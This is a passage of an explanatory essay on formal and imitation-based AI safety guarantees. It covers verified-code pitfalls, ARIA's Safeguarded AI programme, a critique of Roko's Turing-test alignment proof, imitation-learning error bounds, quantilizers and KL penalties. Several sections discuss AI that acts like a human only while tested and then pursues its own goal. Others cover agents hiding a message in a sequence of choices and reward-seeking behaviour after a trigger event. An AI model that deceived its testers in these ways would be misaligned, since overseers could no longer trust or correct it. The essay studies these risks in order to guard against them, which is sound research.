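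Some of the success rates measure less than they seem to. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier method for generating Dafny programs with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark. But 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be, so the verifier had checked little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a proof tied to a separate specification. This criterion is strict, because a program can also state a meaningful requirement in its own code.

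Vempaty and colleagues also built a system in which the proof must always show that the program meets a specification. An AI model writes the specification too. Between 11% and 15% of the system's verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. For example, a program might be meant to find the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. The proof is correct, but for the list 5, 3, 7 the program returns 0 instead of 7.

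AI systems have also become much better at proving mathematical theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro report that OpenAI's GPT-f proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020 and that a system from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a proof that Lean's kernel accepts.

These results make it much more plausible that AI systems could supply the long proofs a safety argument needs. However, mathematicians had already settled what to prove. A safety theorem about a power grid would have to include a model of the grid's thousands of lines and millions of customers, and no proof checker could confirm that the model was accurate.

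### ARIA's change of direction

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is putting £59 million into these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to show that AI could run systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper that verifies what it does.

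The programme has since moved away from this plan. In November 2025 it dropped a project to develop specialised AI models because, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple thought general-purpose models were likely to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. In May 2026 the new director, Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, which moved the dropped project's £18 million to tools that help AI agents build models and proofs. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

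ARIA also cancelled its planned second round of projects on physical systems. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, but it looks like a retreat to the area where modelling is easiest, as Dickson might have predicted. Physical applications such as energy and transport remain a longer-term aim.

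There is good evidence that verified software can withstand attack. In an earlier American military research programme, components such as the seL4 kernel held up when expert teams tried to break into real systems, including a helicopter. Proofs of this kind give stronger assurance that code enforces an agent's intended limits, and AI could make them much easier to produce. Ammann expects that trust will then depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs. Part of the current programme therefore develops ways for people to examine these, such as having AI systems search for cases where a specification permits something its writers did not intend.

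## If every part behaves like a human, is the whole aligned?

Nobody knows how to write a full specification for a superintelligence, but people have long experience of how other people behave. Developers could therefore use human behaviour as the specification. They would build agents that behave like people, put them in the positions people hold now, and expect the results people would have achieved.

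*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) calls a machine "behaviorally aligned" if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from a human's, and treats value alignment as a special case. This definition is based on Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, which a machine passes if a human judge cannot identify it as a machine after a few minutes of conversation.

*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, an essay Roko posted on the forum LessWrong on December 31, 2024, turns a similar idea into a proof. Roko argues that if machines can pass a much stricter Turing test, people could build a provably aligned superintelligence from a large organisation of such machines. The main step is standard in cryptography, but Roko leaves out the arithmetic the result depends on.

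### The strong Turing test

Roko's strong Turing test is the assumption that for every human H, there is a machine m(H) that no detector can distinguish from H by their outputs. The detector may combine people and machines in any way, as long as it uses at most 10³⁰ computing operations in total. A second version of the essay raises the limit to 10³⁵. The detector compares many copies of H, each living through about a year, with many copies of m(H). The copies start in various ordinary states, such as sleepy, surprised or slightly tipsy.

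Nobody could carry out this test as described, because nobody can copy a person and run the same year again. Roko only needs such machines to exist, and argues that they can exist because the brain is a kind of computer, just as the heart is a pump. Another machine could compute the same function, and nobody could tell the two apart by testing them. The brain is noisy, but Roko argues it must correct most of its noise, since otherwise nobody could think coherently for long.

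This makes it plausible that a very good copy could exist, but not that anyone can build one. Spencer Ericson, who commented on the essay, accepted the first claim and doubted the second. Roko, in *All of Roko's Comments + Replies*, asks what the obstacle could be when OpenAI's o1 model already matched the top 1% of people on most short tasks. But a model can match people's abilities without resembling a person. One that proves theorems far faster than H would fail the test because of its speed, and developers would have to remove its extra abilities without disturbing anything else. Ericson also pointed out that nobody had planned in detail what o1 would be good and bad at, whereas a copy of a person has to get those details right.

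### Two definitions of alignment

The essay contains two definitions of an aligned AI system:

- Under the first, the system is aligned if every outcome for the world has exactly the probability it would have had under the current human system of government.
- The second is relative to a utility function U, which gives each outcome a score. The system is aligned if its scores have the same probabilities as those of the best possible human team, with at most 10 billion members and roughly the resources Earth has now.

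A system that produces the same results as today's governments can meet the first definition without being a superintelligence. Any superhuman ability has to come from the second definition. Roko considers the best possible team "certainly vastly superhuman", which is reasonable because ten billion ideally chosen and organised people should easily outperform the tens of thousands of experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition.

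However, the second definition works for any U, including one that rewards cruelty. Somebody still has to choose U, and this brings back the problem of writing a specification.

### Replacing people one at a time

The proof starts with the actual world and replaces one person, such as the president of the United States, with the most accurate possible machine copy. If this changed the probability of some outcome, such as a war, by a detectable amount, the rest of the world would be a detector. One could put either the president or the copy in office and guess which it was from what happened. Under the strong Turing test assumption, no detector can do this, so the replacement makes no detectable difference.

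The same argument applies to replacing the next person. Roko repeats the step until machines have replaced everyone with any formal or informal influence, and concludes that each outcome has the same probability as at the start. For the second definition, the proof starts with the best possible team instead of the present population.

Roko suggests giving the machines the information that officials would receive and having robotic police and soldiers carry out the machines' decisions, so in practice nobody would have to remove the people first.

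### A hybrid argument without its sum

Cryptographers call this kind of proof a hybrid argument. To compare two systems that differ in many places, they construct a chain of intermediate systems, or hybrids, each differing from the next in only one place. Irpan (2016) stresses in *Hybrid Argument* that the method works only if neighbouring hybrids are very similar.

A short example comes from pseudorandom generators. Such a generator, G, turns a short random string s into a longer one that no fast test can tell from a truly random string. Malkin and Kang (2014), in *Hybrid Arguments*, prove that applying G twice is also safe. They compare G(G(s)) with a truly random string by way of a hybrid, G(r), where r is truly random:

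- If a fast test could tell G(G(s)) from G(r), one could use it to tell G(s) from r, by applying G to the unknown string and then running the test. But G's security rules this out.
- No fast test can tell G(r) from a truly random string, again because G is secure.

A test's advantage is the difference between the probabilities that it outputs "yes" for one system and for the other. If no fast test has an advantage above ε at either step, none has an advantage above 2ε over both steps combined.

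Roko's half-replaced worlds correspond to G(r). Let Pᵢ be the probability of some outcome after i replacements, and suppose that each replacement changes it by at most ε. After N replacements,

|P₀ − P_N| ≤ |P₀ − P₁| + |P₁ − P₂| + … + |P_{N−1} − P_N| ≤ Nε.

Roko's essay infers that all the replacements together make no detectable difference because no single one does, but ten billion undetectable differences can add up to a very noticeable one. Cryptographers avoid this problem by letting the number of steps grow no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, such as the length of a key, while ε shrinks faster than any such power. A long enough key therefore makes Nε as small as desired. Roko's essay has a fixed N of up to ten billion and never gives a value for ε or works out Nε.

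To keep the total change below 1% with N = 10¹⁰, ε must be below 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. A similar sum shows that this would be hard to confirm. *Lecture 3* (Katz, Anand and colleagues, 2004) uses a hybrid argument to extend the security of an encryption scheme from one message to many. The same argument applies to repeated observations of a person and a copy. Making n observations raises a detector's advantage at most n-fold, so a detector needs at least about 1/ε observations, or a trillion, to detect a difference of ε.

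Each observation in Roko's test lasts about a year, so the whole human population would need 125 years to provide the trillion observations for testing only one copy. A trillion is also the figure for the favourable case, in which the copy occasionally does something that the person never does. If the difference is a slight shift in a choice that the person makes about half the time, the detector has to distinguish it from ordinary random variation, which takes on the order of 1/ε² observations, or 10²⁴.

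A small organisation could tolerate a larger ε. If a grid company replaced its 1,000 employees, an ε of one in 100,000 would keep the total below 1%. That would still take at least about 100,000 observed years per employee.

### Do small errors really add up?

Nε is an upper limit, and the actual change may be far smaller. Most people have almost no effect on whether a war starts, and errors in different directions can cancel. But copies made by the same training method may well have the same error.

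If 100 million voters each choose between candidates A and B by tossing a fair coin, A's total has a mean of 50 million votes and a standard deviation of 5,000, and A wins half the time. If every voter is replaced with a copy that chooses A with probability 50.01%, A gains 10,000 votes on average, which is two standard deviations, and wins about 98% of the time.

You would have to observe one voter's copy in about 25 million elections for the sampling error to be as small as this bias. On average, each replacement changes A's chance of winning by about five in a billion, yet all the replacements together almost decide the election. If each copy's bias had the same size but a random direction, the biases would typically add up to about one vote, and A's chances would barely change.

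Real voters don't toss coins, and few elections are so finely balanced, but the example shows that Nε is more than a technicality. Whether the copies' errors share a direction matters more than how large the errors are, and testing one copy at a time may never reveal a shared direction.

### Is the detector large enough?

The detector in the proof consists of everyone who has not yet been replaced, the machines, and the rest of the world. The strong Turing test applies only if together they use no more than 10³⁰ operations.

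Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimates that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the human brain's abilities. At that rate, eight billion brains use 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second, or about 2.5 × 10³² a year. They would exceed Roko's first budget in about a day and a half, so the proof doesn't cover the outcome of a four-year presidency, or even of a single week.

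The budget of 10³⁵ covers about 400 years. But Carlsmith is very unsure about the brain and considers anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible. At the low end, one year of the world still takes more than the smaller budget, and at the high end, the larger budget covers only about four years. These figures also leave out the world's computers and everything else that affects what people do.

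The detector may also have to compare many runs of the world to find differences. The larger budget allows about 400 runs of one year each, which would reveal a difference of roughly 1% at best, so a copy that changed the probability of war by one in a thousand would probably pass. Multiplying that error by ten billion gives a limit of ten million, which places no constraint on the outcome because a change in probability can never exceed one. Assuming ε = 10⁻¹² from the start, as a cryptographer would, avoids the repeated runs. The detector then has to fit only one run into its budget, but the assumption is much stronger than the one Roko states.

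Roko anticipates part of this objection and suggests that a detector could watch only the exchanges between one person and their surroundings, not the whole world. One human-level observer uses about 3 × 10²² operations a year. The smaller budget would cover about 32 million years of observation, enough to notice events that happen about once in ten million years. With ten billion copies, the limit on the total change is then 1,000, which again rules nothing out. The larger budget would cover about three trillion years, just enough to bring that limit down to 1%.

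But an observer of this kind may not recognise the differences that matter. Suppose a copy of a finance minister tends to choose a slightly different word than the minister would in a statement about the currency. Both versions look ordinary to the observer, but thousands of traders who study every word see a hint of devaluation. The world can react to patterns that no single observer would find, which is why the proof used the world as the detector.

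One commenter thought that a budget of 10³⁰ made the test far too hard, and put the chance of an AI system passing it below 1%. That complaint and the complaint that the budget is too small can both be right, because the budget is enormous for anyone who has to build the copy but still too small for the proof.

### Behaving well only while watched

Most of the discussion under the essay was about deception. A clever AI system might notice that it was being tested, act exactly like a human until the test ended, and then pursue its own goal. One critic compared the strong Turing test to a trustworthiness test for bank tellers. If someone passes, gets hired and steals the money, it makes no sense to reply that they failed the test after all, because the bank uses the test to decide whom to trust before giving them access to the money. The test is also nearly useless if the applicants include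 con artists who are good at acting.

Roko replies that the strong Turing test is a mathematical criterion, not a test anybody carries out. Like a building's centre of mass, it exists whether or not anyone has measured it. An AI system that behaves like H for a year and then turns on its owners was never indistinguishable from H. The critic answers that the argument then amounts to "aligned AI = aligned AI". Roko disagrees, because a human might also turn on people, and the copy only has to do so with the same probability. We know from history what happens when millions of humans live together, so the assumption that machines would behave like them is informative.

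Roko is right that the proof survives this objection, because a theorem can assume anything about its components. But the reply means that testing can't establish whether a particular machine meets the assumption, since Santos-Grueiro's result on finite tests applies here too. Ericson asked how long a copy would keep behaving indistinguishably, and Roko conceded that nobody can guarantee it.

In practice, Roko would have developers look for the smallest model that imitates a human, because a small model has no room for exotic behaviour. They could use a slightly superhuman AI system to produce carefully controlled training data, then train a model with a limited number of parameters on that data.

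Choosing the smallest model that fits the data might help against a superhuman schemer that convincingly imitates a human, since a system containing both the schemer and the imitation is presumably larger than the imitation alone. But developers generally cannot find the smallest such model, or know that they have found it. Limiting the size to what a human needs would not prevent deception either, because people can deceive, and a model large enough to imitate a deceptive person is large enough to deceive.

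### Unfamiliar situations and groups

Another commenter suggested that copies might behave like people in familiar situations but not in new ones, particularly once they became superintelligent. Roko answered that they would not become superintelligent, because their training would have finished. A copy that computes the same function as the brain also gives the same answers to unfamiliar inputs, and machine learning will find that function if it has enough data and a preference for simple functions.

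The first part of this reply is too hasty, because people learn a great deal in a year and a copy that learned nothing would fail the strong Turing test. A copy has to change with experience even if nobody trains it. The test covers only about a year of such changes, and a government needs to last longer. After 50 years, many of today's officials will have died, and people not yet born will hold office. A system that matches what human government would have done must somehow include copies of those people too.

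The rest of the reply depends on the copy having learned exactly the right function. Finite data about H's ordinary life may fit many functions that differ in extraordinary situations, such as governing through a robotic army. That situation may affect the people outside the machines even more than the copies. The proof compares only the outputs of a person and a copy. If citizens know that a machine now governs them and that robots enforce its orders, they may revolt against decisions they would have accepted from a president. The copies would then receive different inputs than a human government would, so even perfect copies could lead to a different outcome.

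The same commenter also suggested that individually perfect copies might behave unexpectedly as a group, like grains of sand that form a stable pile until one more grain starts an avalanche. Roko answers that a group of faithful copies has the same range of behaviour as the group of humans they copy. A thousand piles made from the same well-mixed sand will differ slightly, but they will all behave like sand.

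Roko has the better argument here when ε is small enough. The proof for each thermostat held only if no other heater was running, but the strong Turing test places no such restriction on the copy's surroundings, which may include any number of other copies. Groups of copies would still have panics, fashions and wars, but with about the same probabilities as groups of people. If ε is too large, the objection still applies, as the election example shows. Teams of today's AI agents provide little evidence either way, because those agents are not close copies of particular people.

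### Humans as the standard

Another objection is that the goal is wrong even if the proof is correct, because a faithful copy of human institutions would be misaligned in the same ways they are. One commenter noted that dictators cling to power and resist correction, that officials take bribes or pursue targets that no longer serve their purpose, and that states have built pyramids, committed genocide and attacked their neighbours.

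Roko replies that people would at least get the outcome they would have had without AI, and that nobody else had proposed a system with this property. Someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone would regard that as a great success. This is a fair defence of the first definition as a minimum standard, but the definition is far from the usual meaning of "aligned". If a government's officials would have started a war for their own benefit, the first definition requires their copies to be just as likely to start it, and a system that refused would count as misaligned.

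The commenter also pointed out that the plan does nothing to stop somebody else from building another kind of dangerous superintelligence. Roko agreed that this needs a separate solution, and divided the task into three problems: making machines that imitate humans, solving the usual problems of human politics, and preventing others from building superintelligent systems that nobody understands. A critic objected that all three are hard and that failure at any of them would be catastrophic. Roko replied that the first is probably the easiest by far.

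### Faster copies and people who never lived

The proof replaces each person with one copy that works at the same speed. It does not cover running many copies of the best agents or running them faster than any person thinks, which are the main reasons to expect an organisation of AI agents to become superintelligent.

Suppose the grid company runs a copy of its best engineer a thousand times faster. In one calendar year, the copy gains a thousand years of experience, most of it spent waiting for slower human colleagues. No engineer has ever lived like this, so there is no human behaviour for the copy to match. One commenter mentioned a related proposal to simulate the best alignment researchers at high speed in a sealed environment and build whatever superintelligence they recommend. The replacement argument doesn't support this proposal, though it may still be a good idea for other reasons.

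Many copies of one person raise a similar problem. Another commenter proposed putting a copy of a single good person in charge, like a king. When Roko called this a very unusual arrangement, the commenter suggested using copies of that person in many roles, including as a fast judge of whether an AI system's outputs are safe. But a thousand copies of one engineer may all miss a flaw in a repair plan that one of a thousand different engineers may notice. We have no record of how often this would happen, because no company has ever had a thousand identical employees.

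That leaves the second definition as the only source of superhuman ability, and it relies on people who may never have lived, because Roko allows the best possible team to include any human who could naturally exist. If the strong Turing test holds for all such people, their copies exist in the same abstract sense as the lookup table in the nonconstructive argument for aligned superintelligence. But for people who never lived, developers have no recordings, letters or brain scans to make copies from, and no person to compare them with.

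Restricting the team to living people would provide some data, but nobody knows which team is best. There are about 3 × 10⁹² ways to choose ten people from a population of eight billion, and testing even one team properly would mean letting it run the world.

### The theorem that remains

We can repair the proof by stating its assumptions. Take an organisation of N people and a fixed period. Suppose that each person has a machine counterpart, and that the people around it react to it just as they would to the person. Suppose also that, over that period, no detector as large as the rest of the world can distinguish any person from their counterpart with an advantage above ε. Then replacing all N people changes the probability by at most Nε for any outcome that such a detector could recognise.

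This makes close imitation of a human a compositional property, even when the parts interact, though the error grows with the number of parts. The guarantee is that the whole behaves much as a group of humans would, so an organisation of copies is only as well aligned as the people it replaces would have been.

The hard part is obtaining a small enough ε for a real machine. Roko offers no method, but Irpan noticed that hybrid arguments also appear in the theory of imitation learning. In that field, an agent learns from examples of an expert's behaviour, and theorems bound how much worse than the expert it can perform.

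## Which guarantees can a human-imitating component carry?

Suppose the grid company records one of its engineers at work and trains an agent to predict what she does in each situation, a method called behaviour cloning. The agent then takes over her eight-hour shift and makes one decision a minute. Even if it predicts her recorded decisions almost perfectly, it may do much worse on the shift, because its own mistakes can lead to situations she never let arise.

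### How errors compound

Let ε be the probability that the agent chooses wrongly in a situation like those in the recordings, and T the number of decisions. In the worst case, the first mistake leads somewhere so unfamiliar that every later decision is wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then spoils T decisions, one at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong decisions is therefore at most

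ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the slightly looser bound T²ε in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that this bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor for general losses, because errors can grow this fast even in a world with only three states.

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and a shift has T = 480 decisions, the sum above allows 11.5 wrong decisions per shift and T²ε allows 23. If mistakes didn't cause further mistakes, the expected number would be Tε, or 0.048. Over a week of 10,080 decisions, T²ε is larger than T, so the T²ε bound allows every decision to be wrong.

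Better training can bring the bound down to about Tε. In one method, the agent acts during training and the engineer marks what she would have done in each situation it reaches, so it learns to correct its own mistakes. This helps only if mistakes are recoverable. If μ is the most harm a single wrong action can do when the engineer takes over immediately afterwards, the bound is roughly μTε. Switching off the wrong line for a minute may do little harm, but a mistake that blacks out the region for the rest of the shift makes μ as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. The company would also have to let a half-trained agent make mistakes, presumably in a simulator, and that brings back the problem of modelling the grid.

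Foster and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning can do better than the old analysis suggests. They train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model by −ln p when it gave probability p to the action the expert took. Suppose that one of N candidate models matches the expert exactly, and give each whole shift a score between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average score is below the expert's by at most

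√(2 ln(N/δ)/n),

where n is the number of recorded shifts. The length of the shift doesn't appear. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert.

However, the bound does depend on the number of models, N. A network with a million 16-bit parameters, which is tiny by current standards, gives N = 2^(16,000,000). Keeping the shortfall below 1% would then take about 220 billion recorded shifts. Networks often learn from far less data than such worst-case bounds require, but trust in those networks has to rest on something other than the bound.

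### When no model matches the expert

Also, probably no candidate model matches a human exactly. If the recordings leave out something the engineer noticed, such as a colleague shouting across the control room, no model can reproduce her decisions from the recordings alone.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Their results cover language models, which learn by behaviour cloning when they predict a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If no candidate matches the source of the data, this training can produce a squared error that exceeds the best candidate's by a factor proportional to the sequence length H.

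*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how with a small example. An expert gives a sequence of H yes-or-no answers. Usually the expert tosses a fair coin for each, but in a rare situation, with probability 1/H, every answer is yes. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 1. At θ = 0 it tosses fair coins in both situations, so it is wrong only in the rare one. But the logarithmic loss adds up over all H answers, so the rare situation adds enough to the loss that training settles on θ = 1. This makes the model less wrong in the rare situation but slightly wrong in the common one. With H = 10,000, it answers yes 50.25% of the time in the common situation, which is 25 extra yeses in 10,000 answers, or half a standard deviation.

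Rohatgi and colleagues show that a different method could keep the factor constant regardless of sequence length, but it is computationally impractical. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can incur a factor proportional to the sequence length, H. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues presented an efficient algorithm whose factor grows only as √H. For a sequence of 10,000 answers, that is about 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. They also proved that no efficient algorithm of the same kind can do better in general, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for all problems in NP. Their algorithm handles only simple models that make yes-or-no choices from a fixed list of features, whereas the networks behind today's agents learn their own features.

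### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Behaviour cloning always produces an action, even where the data give no guidance. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that sometimes hands the decision back to the human. Most earlier theory let the agent start afresh after a failure, like a driver who gets a new car after every crash. This imitator has only one life and learns while it works. At each step:

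1. It holds a list of possible models of the human, each with a weight. Whenever the human acts, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability which that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and the result is called the posterior.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
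3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any kept model gives.
4. It chooses actions with these probabilities. They usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the human to choose.

Suppose the grid agent keeps two plausible models of the engineer. One assigns a probability of 90% to waiting, 10% to rerouting power and 0% to shutting a line down. The other assigns 70%, 25% and 5%. The agent takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, which are 70%, 10% and 0%, and asks the engineer the remaining 20% of the time. It never shuts the line down on its own, because one model gives that action a probability of 0%.

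The guarantee assumes that the true model of the human is on the list, with some starting weight w. The true model then stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator's own probability of taking any action is no higher than the human's. If the imitator asks the human with probability θ, the human may also choose that action, so the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the human acted alone. If θ never exceeds 1% during a 480-step shift, no event becomes more than 1.01⁴⁸⁰, or about 119, times as likely as it would be under the human.

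A new imitator asks much more often than that, and the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers it from the start. Let p be the probability of some event within t steps if the human acts throughout. Leaving out a smaller logarithmic term, the event's probability under the imitator, while the true model is among those kept, is at most

t²s / (ln(t²s/27p))³, where s = Aα⁻³(24/w + 12)

and A is the number of available actions. As p approaches zero, so does the bound, but extremely slowly. With ten actions, w = 1/1,000, α = 1/100,000 and a 480-step shift, the bound is below 1% only if p is less than about one in 10⁷⁷⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. In practice, the theorem therefore protects against things the human would never do, not against things the human would do very rarely.

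The limit on how often the imitator asks questions is just as loose. The cubed probabilities of asking at each step, summed over all time, have an expected total of at most s. So the imitator asks less and less often, but with the numbers above it could still ask 1% of the time for 10²⁶ steps.

It did much better in a toy experiment. The human was a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients, deciding at random, with fixed probabilities, whether each restaurant should have features such as a Michelin star. A client quit if the choices clearly stopped matching those probabilities. The imitator started with about half a million models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the agent about 487 times per run, or in 1.5% of steps, and no client ever quit. Clients wanted a restaurant in only three eighths of the steps, and it asked in about 4% of those. The models included the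 true one by design, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the true model is missing. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that for real people, every model will be at least slightly wrong.

The theorem also assumes a fair environment, in which an action has the same effect regardless of who chose it. This assumption fails if, for example, citizens would revolt against a machine's orders but not against the same orders from a president.

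### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to irreversible mistakes. Its agent asks a human mentor for help when its current situation is too far from those in which the mentor has already advised it. Without help, no agent could have a useful guarantee, because an untried action might lead to permanent success or permanent ruin.

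They prove that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's and that the share of steps on which it asks the mentor falls towards zero, even if it never meets the same situation twice. The mentor's policy must again belong to a known class. The proof also assumes that advice carries over between similar situations, with a loss at most proportional to the distance between them. Whether this assumption holds depends on how one measures similarity, because two readings on either side of a safety threshold may be numerically close and still call for opposite actions.

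The number of questions grows in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent that makes a million decisions asks about 32,000 times if n is 1, 530,000 times if n is 10 and 930,000 times if n is 100. A power grid has thousands of lines. Unless a few numbers can summarise everything that matters about its state, an agent with this guarantee would ask almost all the time.

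### Quantilizers

A perfect imitator is only as good as the person it imitates. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which she presented in 2016, gives up some of the safety of imitation for better results. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximises expected utility.

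Let γ(a) be the probability that a human would take action a. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones whose probabilities under γ add up to q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to γ. With q = 1 it imitates the human, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

Its utility function may leave out something important, so let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which is never negative. The kept actions have a total probability of q under γ, and dividing by q makes them sum to 1. The quantilizer's probability Q(a) for any action is therefore at most γ(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

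Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

So the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the human's, even if nobody knows c. If one in 100,000 of the engineer's repair plans causes a blackout that costs £100 million, the average cost is £1,000 per plan. A quantilizer that picks from the best 10% of plans then has an expected cost of at most £10,000, and one that picks from the best 1% has an expected cost of at most £100,000. A maximiser might choose a plan that is certain to cause a blackout, if that plan scored highest.

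The bound can be much weaker for a series of choices. If the harms of k separate choices add up, the factor is still 1/q. But harm may come from a particular combination of choices, as it did with the two thermostats, and a combination can become (1/q)ᵏ times as likely. With q = 0.1, ten choices give a factor of ten billion. An agent that picks the better of two equally likely actions each minute only doubles the probability of each choice, but over a 480-minute shift it could encode any 480-bit message, including a computer program. To keep the factor for a whole shift below 100, q would have to be about 0.99 at each step, which is hardly different from imitation. The agent could instead quantilize over plans for the entire shift and keep the factor at 1/q, but it would have to generate and compare complete plans.

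The guarantee also depends on the assumption that hidden effects are only ever bad. *when to use quantilization* points out that if these effects can be good or bad without limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee. For example, suppose that 1% of the engineer's ordinary decisions eventually save £1 billion, and another 1% lose the same amount. Her average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might pick only from the decisions that lose money. The essay adds that imitation can basically produce only a speed superintelligence, not one of higher quality. Quantilizers are therefore most useful for tasks where doing somewhat better than a human is enough and ordinary human attempts carry little hidden risk.

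### Penalties for diverging from a learned imitator

Language-model developers use a related idea. They first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for diverging from the base model. The usual measure of how far a policy π diverges from a base policy β is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/β(a)),

in units called nats. If β never takes some action, any policy that might take it has an infinite penalty. With a human as the base policy, the penalty would therefore exclude everything the human never does.

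But the base policy is only a learned imitation, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this matters. If a person would never take an action but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, an agent can take it every time for a penalty of only 9.2 nats.

More data may not solve the problem. Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the human, giving more weight to shorter programs. Each model has a variant that behaves identically until some new event, such as the first day of 2030, and then seeks maximum reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the weight, and an agent can adopt its behaviour for a one-off penalty of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats. The penalty doesn't grow after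 the event, because the imitator soon assigns the new behaviour a high probability. Training the imitator on more years of human behaviour raises the penalty only slowly, as the simplest events still to come get more complicated.

No computer can run this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, since the student then also stayed silent and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence penalty came at the start, and staying silent after that added little. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the 20-nat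 agent's 88.7% of the time.

Under a 10-nat budget, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The experiment shows that reward training can teach an agent simple behaviour that people rarely or never show. Silence is a harmless failure, though, and the experiment doesn't show an agent escaping human control.

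A KL limit is also weaker than a quantilizer's limit of the same size. A quantilizer over whole conversations with q = 1/22,000 makes no outcome more than 22,000 times as likely as it is under the base policy. KL divergence is an average, so a 10-nat limit allows an agent to do something 1% of the time that the base policy would do with probability 1 in 10⁴³⁴.

Cohen and colleagues propose using the conservative imitator, which asks when it is unsure, as the base policy. As long as the true model of the human is among those the imitator keeps, it never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. The penalty for diverging from the imitator is therefore at least as large as the penalty for diverging from the human, and it is again infinite for anything the human never does. The agent would have to stop and ask whenever the penalty for every action was too large. They expect such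 an agent to be "decently" superhuman at best.

### How close trained models come

Language models satisfy some of the conditions in these theorems. They learn with the logarithmic loss and use the same parameters at every step, as Foster and colleagues' result requires. But nobody can check that some setting of those parameters reproduces a particular person, and developers then use reward training to move the model away from imitation.

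The conservative imitator is further from practice. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no leading language model was trained in a way that reflects it, and that nobody knew how to approximate it efficiently. One could train several models and act only where they agree, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might overlook the same possibility.

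Engineers can get a stronger guarantee today by limiting an imitator's actions directly. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) adds a safety layer to an agent that imitates motorway drivers. The layer allows an action only if the agent could still avoid a collision afterwards, for example by emergency braking, whatever the other drivers do within the limits of a traffic model. It replaces any other action with a safe one. This prevents collisions however badly the agent imitates human drivers, as long as traffic stays within the model's limits.

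How closely the car's driving resembles a human's depends on when engineers add the layer. If they include it during training, the imitation error grows at most in proportion to the length of the drive. If they add it afterwards, the error can grow with the square of the length, because the layer may steer the car into situations the agent never learned to handle.

Asking a human for help becomes harder as an organisation grows. If the grid company ran 1,000 conservative imitators that each made one decision a minute and asked for help as often as the one in the toy experiment, its engineers would face about 15 questions a minute, or about 15,000 if each imitator also ran a thousand times faster than a person.

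## Do safe components make a safe system?

Even if the grid company had a separate proof for each of its 1,000 agents, it would still need to know what the agents might do together. Interactions can go wrong with as few as two agents.

### Two harmless abilities

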